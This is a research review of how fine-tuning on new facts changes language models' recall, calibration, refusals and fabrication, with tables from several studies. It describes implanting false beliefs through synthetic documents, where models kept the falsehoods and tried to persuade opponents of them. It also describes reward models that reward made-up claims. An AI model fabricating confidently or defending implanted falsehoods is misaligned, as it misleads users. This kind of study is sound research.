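Ghosal and colleagues conclude that training on well-known facts works better even when the goal is to improve answers about obscure ones. But training only on HighlyKnown facts made the smallest Qwen model worse at WeaklyKnown facts. The two findings may be about different facts, because a model could get worse at WeaklyKnown facts while improving on the rest of a broad test set.

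### Attention to the name in the question

If the shortcut explanation is right, a model should attend less to names after learning new facts, and Dang and colleagues found that it does. They measured attention to a person's name in the middle and later layers, at the point where the model produces the answer. Training on unknown people reduced this attention compared with training on known people, and accuracy fell along with it. Both fell fastest when the training data contained no known examples of the attribute in question, such as birth year, which is the same condition in which a small number of new facts did severe damage.

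To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, the researchers penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs. Accuracy recovered substantially on the attribute made up of new facts and on real facts from EntityQuestions. But on the real facts, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so something other than attention to the names must explain at least part of that recovery.

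Dang and colleagues also studied how the damage spreads from one task to another. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as naming the academic field that a person's university subject belongs to, and then tested it on reworded tasks about known people. One rewording kept the meaning but used different words. Another asked for the first letter of the field, which keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. The table averages the results over twelve tasks:

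| Test task | Share of tokens in common with the training task | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. The experiment with invented cities kept the wording fixed and varied the names instead. In both experiments, the damage was greatest where the test questions looked most like the training questions. But shared wording alone wasn't enough to cause much damage, since coded places did little harm even though the questions about them were otherwise identical to those about real cities.

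The damage was also easy to repair. In a method called KnownPatch, the model trained first on only new facts and then on known ones. When known facts made up 20% of all the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and on EntityQuestions it was slightly higher. Mixing the same known facts in throughout training worked less well, and much less well when they made up only 5% of the data.

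The repair also worked for attributes missing from the known facts, so the recovery didn't come only from practice on the same kind of question. The tests covered facts the model already knew, so they don't show how many of the new facts it still recalls after the repair. The speed of the recovery suggests that training had mostly made the old facts harder to reach rather than erasing them.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

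Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. Each group's details came from a separate list, so no hometown, for example, appeared in both groups. They then fine-tuned the model only on new people whose details came from the second list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The first group never reappeared in training, so the model must have kept many of the facts about it throughout the collapse.

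Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift shared by all the facts. Questions about hometowns have similar representations, so when all the new answers come from the second list, training pushes the model's answers to every hometown question towards that list. This hides answers from the first list but leaves the differences between individual people mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift no longer helps. It even interferes, because the model rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large shared part makes the part specific to each person smaller. Further training therefore reduces the shift.

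Each old fact also drifts separately, and these changes accumulate. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the model's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When the new answers came from both lists, the pushes largely cancelled out and no collapse occurred.

A real language model doesn't always recover old facts. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked old ones it already knew. Its recall of the old facts fell, then recovered when the new facts were random answers about invented people but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. The researchers suggest that a product's type hints at who makes it, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

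In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost recall of old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model usually recalled more old facts than the ordinary model did.

### Where the explanations overlap

These mechanisms make habit and interference harder to tell apart. The shared shift resembles a habit because it is a learned preference for the kinds of answer found in the new data, but it harms old facts through interference, because their representations overlap with those of the new facts. The shortcut also resembles a habit, since the model learns to rely on the type of question instead of the name. The experiment with coded places rules out a tendency that affects all questions equally, but not one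 that spreads through similar names or wording.

The shortcut and interference between individual facts should matter at different times. Ignoring names helps a model only until it has memorised the new facts, because memorising facts about 10,000 invented places requires using their names to tell them apart. Kaplan and colleagues' models lost accuracy as they memorised, which fits interference better. The main model in the study by Dang and colleagues had memorised only about half of its new facts after three epochs, so the shortcut could have played a larger part. But it can't be the whole explanation there either, because after 20 epochs the model had memorised over 95% of the new facts and its accuracy on the affected attribute was still 48.5% lower than after training on known facts alone.

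Interference can explain why a model stops naming Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, which weakens the case that imitation causes models to lose facts. Imitation remains a possible explanation for fabrication, because interference can't explain why the model names a location for Benedict instead of declining to answer, when it never learned where Benedict is. Self-distillation probably wouldn't prevent that fabrication, because the penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy that was itself trained to answer every question.

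In the biography experiment by Becker and colleagues, the model declined far fewer requests when half of its training claims were new. Interference doesn't readily explain this drop either, but the imitation argument predicts a change in this direction.

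## How sure models are of newly taught facts, and of other answers afterwards

A model that declines fewer requests after learning new facts has probably become more willing to guess. But most experiments that teach models facts record only whether the answers are right. A few also measure confidence, either in the taught facts or in answers to other questions.

### Confidence in edited facts

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained model without retraining it. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities still match accuracy after an edit. They gave five pretrained models, and the chat version of each, false facts such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. They used three editing methods. ROME rewrites the parameters that seem to store the fact, MEND uses small extra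 networks to compute the update, and IKE leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt.

The researchers then asked for the new fact in the original wording and in a paraphrase. Alongside the usual calibration error they used a signed version, in which overconfidence counts as positive and underconfidence as negative:

$$\text{MCS} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_b) - \text{acc}(B_b)\bigr)$$

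This is average confidence minus accuracy. A model that gets 90% of the paraphrased questions right with an average confidence of 60% scores −0.30.

ROME and IKE usually raised accuracy on paraphrases by more than they raised confidence, which left the models less sure of the new facts than they should have been. MEND gave inconsistent results and sometimes failed to change the fact at all. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing stops too early for good calibration, because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other. If the new answer has a probability of 40% and no other answer has more than 20%, it always ranks first, even though the model is only 40% confident in it. Chat models tended to be more overconfident than pretrained ones, which partly offset the underconfidence from editing.

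A model may give a new fact a high probability and still not choose it when the question is asked differently. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited Llama 3 8B with three recent methods. With RLEdit, one of the three, the model gave the new answer to 72.5% of questions, up from 18.1%. The new answer's log-probability exceeded the old one's by 8.17 on average, which makes it about 3,500 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. But when the researchers offered the old and new answers as options and told the model to choose from memory, it picked the new one much less often than its open-ended answers had suggested.

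Gu and colleagues conclude that the model was repeating the new answer without any change to its stored knowledge. The edit may also have been tied to one question format, since trained predictors often fail on multiple choice for that reason. Either way, a developer who measured only the probability of the new answer would have overestimated how firmly the model had learned it.

### Implanted facts under challenge

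Another way to test confidence is to argue with the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They stated the fact in a persuasive system prompt, edited the model's parameters with AlphaEdit, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

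One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To see whether the model would apply it, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also used a second model to argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Models given the persuasive prompt applied the false fact but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

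Taught facts that contradict basic science were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The most plausible taught facts were the hardest to tell from real knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed to flag as false any of the false events set after the training cutoff, and three of the five set before it.

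A model can be about as sure of a falsehood it was trained to believe as of something true. In these experiments, its confidence depended on how the training presented the fact and how plausible the fact was. Such confidence would be useful to a developer teaching true facts, but the experiments didn't quantify it. A judge model marked whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so a model that became hesitant could still look confident.

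Slocum and colleagues also mention that the original model refused about 50% of open-ended questions about the post-cutoff events, while the fine-tuned model refused about 20%. The fine-tuning had covered these events, so it was reasonable for the model to answer more often, even though the drop looks like lost caution. Asking about post-cutoff events that the documents left out would have shown whether the drop in refusals extended beyond what the model was taught.

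### Judging answers on seen and unseen material

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own answers better on material from their training data, as they should if training made them appropriately confident in what they had learned. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose pretraining data is public. Some of their multiple-choice questions came from documents in that data, and others were about events after the models' release. The models answered each question and then judged whether their answer was right.

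The 32-billion-parameter model judged well on seen material and close to chance on unseen material, while the 7-billion-parameter model did the reverse. The last two columns below show what a model with the same accuracy would score by giving the same verdict every time:

| Model and questions | Answers right | Judgements right | Always "right" | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, seen web text | 70.1% | 34.3% | 70.1% | 29.9% |
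| 7B, unseen current events | 32.9% | 66.3% | 32.9% | 67.1% |
| 32B, seen web text | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| 32B, unseen current events | 43.8% | 53.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% |

The small model scored about the same as a model that always rejects its own answers. On seen material, the large one did no better than a model that always accepts its own answers. These figures give little evidence that either model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, though Ye and colleagues conclude that self-assessment is reliable on trained content.

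### New facts in the wrong places

Teaching a model a fact can also change its answers about other things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 odd texts, one text at a time. After training on a text that ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion, the model brought up vermilion when asked about the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

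The researchers call this priming. They measure it by how many times more probable the keyword $k$ becomes after other prompts $c$ on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}\right]$$

The probability a model assigned to the keyword in a text before training on it predicted how much priming would follow. There was little priming when that probability was above about 0.001, and more at lower probabilities. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Priming was much weaker on other themes. For example, learning about vermilion had little effect on answers to questions about jobs. Rewriting the text to introduce the unexpected keyword more gradually, or discarding the largest parameter updates, reduced priming by 50–95%.

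Sun and colleagues report that the new word displaced answers the model had been very sure of. However, the score is a ratio, so a word whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% scores 100 but is still an unlikely answer. The model's wording could also be tentative, as when it wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". The results therefore show that priming makes particular wrong answers more likely, but not that a model becomes surer of its wrong answers in general.

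*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports a broader loss in models after a series of edits through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. It used a measure called AURC, which averages the error rates among the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20% and so on, so lower is better. On questions about subjects separate from the edited ones, AURC rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 in a matched control, meaning that confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right. General capability held steady. The main test had only 174 questions, and the work is about weighing evidence, so it bears only indirectly on recall from memory.

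### Refusals after learning a handful of facts

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, report that new facts make a model "more confident". They taught the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know, sometimes adding facts it knew well, and then asked it 21,036 questions in ten prompts each. Their evidence about confidence is how often the model refused and how varied its answers were:

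| Facts in training | Refusals | Different answers given |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3,189 | 48,136 |
| 1 new | 758 | 48,084 |
| 1 new, 1 known | 816 | 46,966 |
| 1 new, 10 known | 0 | 43,766 |
| 10 new | 0 | 22,804 |
| 10 new, 100 known | 5 | 36,798 |
| 100 new | 1 | 49,403 |
| 500 new, 500 known | 1 | 48,446 |

The original model refused to answer 15% of the time. Training it on one new fact removed three quarters of those refusals, and training it on ten removed them all. For example, the original model said it couldn't verify where John Bigger died, while a fine-tuned one answered "London". Most of the answers that replaced refusals were probably wrong, because after training on ten new facts the model improved on only about 2% of the questions (roughly 440), far fewer than the 15% it had previously refused.

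Adding ten known facts to the one new fact also eliminated refusals, so the table doesn't show that the newness of the facts was responsible. About ten examples of answering directly seem to have been enough, whether or not the model already knew the answers. Training a version on known facts alone would have settled this, but Pletenev and colleagues didn't do so.

The variety of answers is a poor measure of confidence. After learning ten facts, the model answered with the French town Alençon 9,393 times, but a model can repeat the same guess while giving it a low probability. With 100 new facts, answers were slightly more varied than before any training. Some of the repeated answers look like priming. In the run with 500 new and 500 known facts, the model went from always answering 802 questions correctly to never doing so, and for 23% of them its wrong answer came from one of the new facts.

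### Loss on people the model has never seen

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured misplaced confidence more directly. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birthplace, employer and four other details. They then tested it on 16,000 people who weren't in the biographies.

The model can't know an unseen person's birthplace, so the best it can do is give each city a probability equal to its share of the population. The loss from doing this is the no-knowledge baseline. If $P$ is the real distribution of birthplaces and $Q$ is the model's distribution for one unseen person, the expected loss is

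$$-\sum_v P(v)\ln Q(v) = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the baseline. The second term is zero when $Q$ matches $P$ and positive otherwise, so any loss above the baseline means that the model's preferences for that person have no basis.

Suppose there are 100 equally common cities. The baseline loss is $\ln 100$, or 4.61. A model that gives 50% to one arbitrary city and splits the rest evenly has an expected loss of 5.24, and one that gives 90% to one city has an expected loss of 6.83. The second model will occasionally guess right, but its expected loss is still higher because its confidence is unjustified.

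The small model first learned how common each detail was, and its loss stayed at the baseline for a while. When it began to learn about individual people, it also began to make up details about unseen people, and its loss on them rose above the baseline. It still gave its top answer a lower probability for unseen people than for people from its training, so low confidence partly indicated that an answer was made up.

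This happened during pretraining, so imitating better-informed authors in fine-tuning can't be the only source of confident fabrication.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early collapse. When they instead fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely, its knowledge didn't collapse, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. They attribute the collapse to interference between stored facts. They don't analyse whether fine-tuning also made the model more confident about people absent from both stages of training, and the claim about fabrication can't be established without that analysis.

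### When known examples cause the overconfidence

By contrast, in one experiment in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that calibration got worse as the share of Known examples in the training data rose. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, keeping the dataset the same size and varying the mix from all Unknown to all Known examples. The pattern held on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets.

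With Known examples, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing. Higher confidence still lowers the training loss when an answer is already correct, since raising its probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With Unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for Known examples.

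The benefit isn't dependable. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the Known examples from ordinary training sets, calibration improved on one set and worsened on OpenBookQA. Multiple-choice science questions also differ from recalling a birthday, because the right answer is among the options and a model can often work it out. An Unknown example may teach the model how to work out such answers.

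These results are compatible with refusals disappearing. A model fine-tuned on birthdays it can't know may answer every question while its token probabilities stay low, at least until it memorises the dates. It would seem confident to a user who sees only the answers, but not to a researcher who reads the probabilities.

### How strong the direct evidence is

The evidence that teaching a model new facts makes it fabricate more confidently is thin. There is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning on direct answers removes refusals. The best evidence that new facts remove more of them is the biography experiment by Becker and colleagues, which kept the number of refusals in the training data constant but covered only one model and one dataset. None of these experiments includes the comparison needed to show whether new facts raise the probability a model assigns to its fabricated answers or the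 confidence it states in them.

That comparison would need two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned on new facts and one on known facts, with the same question format and number of training steps. Before and after training, researchers would ask both about a separate set of facts that neither had learned, and record refusals, token probabilities and stated confidence. They would also need to test at several points during training, because a model that is still guessing at the new facts may behave differently from one that has memorised them.

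## Experiments that change how a model answers when it does not know

Fine-tuning on new facts may make a model more willing to guess, but fine-tuning can also teach it to decline to answer. To explain both effects, Kang and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model responds to an unfamiliar question in whatever way did best on the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The model would make up a specific answer if those questions came with specific answers, and say "I don't know" if they came with that response.

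### The blind-guess hypothesis

A model can fit a familiar training example by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. It has nothing to draw on for an unfamiliar one, and memorising the answer takes many passes through the data. But it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response goes with unfamiliar examples in general. Kang and colleagues call the best such response a "blind guess". In symbols, it is

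$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\;\sum_{(x,s)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s)$$

Here $P$ is a set of probabilities for the possible responses, and $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Each example pairs a question $x$ with a target response or reward function $s$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the guess is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and defaults to it when later asked an unfamiliar question.

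In supervised fine-tuning, a model that doesn't know the answers gets the lowest loss by matching its probabilities to the proportions of the target responses. Suppose the correct options for the unfamiliar questions are half B and half C. A model that gives 50% to each has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per example, while one that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39.

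Gao's argument about imitation leads to the same result. But real fine-tuning data mix familiar and unfamiliar questions, and Kang and colleagues add that the model treats the two differently, so only the target answers to unfamiliar questions determine how it answers when it does not know.

### Networks that fall back on a constant

The idea grew out of earlier work on neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested what networks predict as their inputs look less and less like the training data, for example when photographs become noisier. Across eight datasets, the predictions tended to move towards a constant. It was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all:

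$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

For a classifier, this constant is the share of each label in the training data, so the network usually becomes less certain as inputs become less familiar.

The researchers traced the effect to weak signals inside the networks. Unusual inputs produced activations that matched the network's weights poorly, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the biases, which are numbers the network adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant prediction.

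A network can become cautious on unfamiliar inputs if the cautious answer is the best one to give when ignoring the input. In one experiment, a network sorted images into ten classes, with a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always picking the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, while always abstaining earns 0. A network trained to predict the reward for each choice fell back on these averages when the images were noisy, and so abstained more often. An ordinary classifier hardly ever abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

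Images altered on purpose to fool a network were an exception, pushing its predictions away from the constant. Adding one kind of noise to photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts that many networks fall back on a constant, but argues that this can be more dangerous than a wild prediction because a plausible value arouses less suspicion. A birthday invented by a language model is dangerous for the same reason.

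The 2023 formula for the fallback sums over all the training data, whereas the later one, for language models, sums only over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The cause of the fallback may not be the same either. A noisy photograph differs in form from a clean one, but a question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as any other question. Kang and colleagues didn't examine Llama's activations to see whether the signal weakens in the same way.

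### Changing the answers to unfamiliar exam questions

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis mainly on Llama 2 7B, which they fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the pretrained model a few solved examples and recorded the probability it gave to the letter of the correct answer.

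The experiment used two training sets, each with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the first, the target letters were spread evenly over A to D for both kinds of question. In the second, this was still true for familiar questions, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly spread targets approached an even spread across A, B, C and D, while the other model's predictions approached half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

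The uneven training set also makes it possible to compare the new formula with the 2023 one, because they predict different fallbacks:

| Examples that determine the fallback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Unfamiliar examples only | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Kang and colleagues describe the predictions as approaching half B and half C, which favours the new formula. They show this in charts without printing the values, so it isn't clear how close the predictions came to an even split.

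A model that gives each of four options 25% is well calibrated on questions where it can only guess, though a user who sees just the chosen letter can't tell that it is guessing. The model that learned to favour B and C would be overconfident on a test whose correct letters are spread evenly, because it would give 50% to an answer that is right only 25% of the time. Unfamiliar examples can therefore make a model's probabilities too high when their answers follow a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere, but they don't always do so.

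### Where to put "I don't know"

For open questions, the researchers used TriviaQA and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the pretrained model's twelve sampled answers were wrong. They then compared three sets of target responses:

| Target responses | Behaviour on increasingly unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, correct answers on the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
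| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | No increase in "I don't know" |

The random placement controls for the possibility that a model has only learned to decline more often, rather than when to decline. Both models trained to say "I don't know" saw the phrase equally often, so only its placement can explain why one of them used it selectively.

Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 training questions are unfamiliar to the model. If exactly those are labeled "I don't know", that phrase becomes the model's best guess for every unfamiliar question, and nothing in the training data encourages using it on familiar ones. If the 4,000 labels are placed at random, about 1,600 fall on unfamiliar questions and 2,400 on familiar ones. The phrase is then the target for about 40% of each group, and a model that copies these proportions will refuse 40% of the questions it could have answered.

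Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the TriviaQA experiments on Mistral 7B. Gekhman and colleagues had also relabelled Unknown examples in this way. At early stopping, their model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

Which questions are unfamiliar depends on the model, so a dataset labelled for one model may assign "I don't know" to the wrong questions for another. A larger model trained on labels made for Llama would learn to decline questions it can answer.

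### Working out the reward for abstaining

The hypothesis makes a different prediction for reinforcement learning, where the best blind guess is the response that earns the highest average reward on the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version of the experiment and 0 in another. The model could abstain by choosing an extra option, E, on MMLU and by saying "I don't know" on TriviaQA.

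A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

$$0.25\times 2+0.75\times(-3)=-1.75$$

This beats abstaining when abstaining costs 3 points, and loses to it when abstaining costs nothing. More generally, if the model has a chance $p$ of being right and abstaining earns $a$, answering pays when

$$2p-3(1-p)>a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{a+3}{5}$$

When $a=-3$, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right, but when $a=0$, it should answer only if it is more than 60% confident. Benchmarks that penalize errors create the same rule as $a=0$.

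The formula also shows that scoring abstention slightly above an error may not be enough to discourage guessing. If abstaining scored −2, the threshold would be 20%, so a blind guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right, would still score better on average than abstaining. On an open trivia question, where a blind guess might be right 2% of the time, guessing would score −2.9 on average and the model should abstain.

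The models behaved as predicted. They mostly answered familiar questions correctly under either reward. As the questions became less familiar, the models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more, while those that lost nothing abstained more. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on TriviaQA.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers used supervised examples to teach the models to abstain half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. Schulman and Goldberg recommended this order. The models therefore already abstained sometimes when reinforcement learning began, and the reward could reinforce or discourage this from the start. Reinforcement learning can also undo the supervised training, as it did in the models that lost 3 points for abstaining.

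A model trained by reinforcement learning may guess differently on unfamiliar questions from one trained by supervised fine-tuning. If the correct letter were B for 40% of these questions and each of the other three letters for 20%, supervised fine-tuning would favour guessing in those proportions. A model trained purely for reward would do best by always choosing B, for an average reward of −1, compared with −1.6 for guessing in proportion. Reinforcement learning could therefore turn a mild preference for B into near-certainty, even though the model knows no more than before.

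### Why reward models guess too

A program can check short answers against the correct ones. Biographies are harder to check because they contain many claims, so developers often train a reward model to score them. A reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model, and it can't determine whether a claim is true if it never learned the relevant fact. According to the hypothesis, its scores should then resemble those given to unfamiliar examples in its own training.

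Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score answers to MMLU and TriviaQA questions as correct (1) or incorrect (0). Half of the familiar examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one training set and all incorrect in the other. On unfamiliar test questions, scores moved towards 1 for models trained on the first set and towards 0 for models trained on the second, whether or not the answer was correct.

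The researchers expected the reward model to do more harm by scoring responses too high than by scoring them too low. They scored long responses by giving +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a response scores higher if it leaves out a false claim. If the reward model scores a false claim as true, training encourages the language model to make more claims like it. If it scores a true claim as false, the language model learns to leave such claims out, which makes its responses less informative but not less accurate.

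Suppose a reward model estimates the chance $r$ that each unfamiliar claim is true, and the expected reward for including the claim is $5r-3$, which is positive when $r$ is above 60%. If 80% of the unfamiliar claims in the reward model's training data were true, it would estimate 80% for claims it couldn't judge and give them an average reward of +1. If only 30% of such claims are true when the language model being trained writes them, the correct average reward is −1.5, so training would reward the language model for making things up.

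This situation can easily arise when the reward model is trained on text from a more knowledgeable model. Kang and colleagues' "standard" reward model was a Llama 2 7B trained on GPT-3.5 responses, which can include true claims about things Llama never learned. The reward model can learn from these claims to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Schulman warned about the same mismatch in training small models on ChatGPT's answers.

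To build what they call a conservative reward model, the researchers took the training responses from the same pretrained model that they would turn into the reward model:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to write biographies, or show it a few examples in the prompt.
2. Have it respond to a large set of prompts.
3. Score the claims in its responses for accuracy.
4. Train the reward model, starting from the same pretrained model, on these scores.

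When the model writes about something it doesn't know, most of what it writes is false. The reward model lacks the same knowledge, so most claims unfamiliar to it have low scores in its training data, and it learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores in general.

The scores came from FActScore, an automatic system that splits a response into individual claims and checks them against retrieved text. It was too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, but each reward model needed only 10,000 labelled examples per task.

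### Results on biographies and plot summaries

Kang and colleagues compared the reward models on biographies of people and plot summaries of books and films. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on opening sentences from Wikipedia, then continued with reinforcement learning using one reward model or the other. FActScore measured the share of true claims in the responses:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
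|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A share of 0.80 means roughly one false claim for every four true ones. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the plot summaries contained more false claims than true ones.

At every level of unfamiliarity, the model trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims than either the supervised model or the one trained with the standard reward model. It still made at least as many true claims as the supervised model, and about as many as the one trained with the standard reward model.

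When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For the more obscure *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films with puppets, which was much closer to the truth, although the researchers marked "short films" as false.

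Leaving out unfamiliar claims suits long responses better than a flat "I don't know", because a model usually has some knowledge of the subject. Writing supervised targets that keep only the familiar claims would take a lot of work, while a reward for each claim lets the model learn which ones to omit.

Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated the scores of unfamiliar responses. This fits the explanation, but only the conservative one had learned from text by the same base model whose responses it would later score, so it may simply have been more accurate on that kind of text. A cleaner test would keep the GPT-3.5 responses and remove the true claims that Llama doesn't know. FActScore also provided both the training scores and the final evaluation, so the models may have learned to exploit some of its mistakes.

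### Later evidence and the limits of the hypothesis

The evidence comes from two models with 7 billion parameters, and the MMLU, reward-model and long-response tests used only Llama 2. Each fine-tuned model did one narrow task, such as writing biographies, unlike a commercial assistant, which handles many. Direct retests of the formula by other groups are hard to find, though later experiments are relevant to parts of it.

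The prediction about rewards has held up best. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards based only on whether the answer is right improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. In *KnowRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model received no positive reward for refusing during training. It refused more at first, apparently because it lost points for errors, and then learned to guess instead. The blind-guess formula explains the eventual guessing but not the early rise in refusals, since it describes only the best response, not how training reaches it.

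*TruthRL* (2025) trains a model by scoring several responses to the same question and reinforcing those that score above the average. A correct answer scores +1, an expression of uncertainty 0 and an error −1. If three responses are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstention. If two are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25, so training discourages the abstention. Abstention did become more common on questions where no response was right, and less common where at least one was. A model can therefore learn to abstain on particular kinds of question without anyone first labelling them as unfamiliar.

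The hypothesis could also explain the biography experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which a model declined 43% of requests after training on known claims but less than 3% when half of the claims were new. If the refusals in the training data mostly concerned things the model didn't know, then refusing was the best blind guess when the answers contained only known claims. Once many answers contained new claims, answering became the usual response to unfamiliar material. This would also explain why the refusal rate changed little more when all the claims were new.

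A result from Pletenev and colleagues fits less well with the idea that only unfamiliar examples determine a model's fallback. They removed three quarters of a chat model's refusals by teaching it one new fact, and the rest by adding ten facts it already knew. If the idea were right, the known facts should have made no difference, although the extra training might explain part of the effect.

The formula also can't be literally true of open questions, because a guess that ignored the question entirely would sometimes answer "Who wrote this book?" with a date. A more realistic version is the shortcut Ghosal and colleagues describe, in which a model answers any question about someone's job with a common occupation such as "actor". That guess depends on the type of question but not on the person.

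Longer training may move a model's answers further from what the formula describes. Early in the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the small model made little use of people's names and behaved much as the formula describes. But once it began to learn about individuals, it did worse on unseen people than blind guessing would. That model was pretrained from scratch, so fine-tuned models may behave differently. Kang and colleagues don't report how their models' fallback changes as the models memorise more of the unfamiliar examples.

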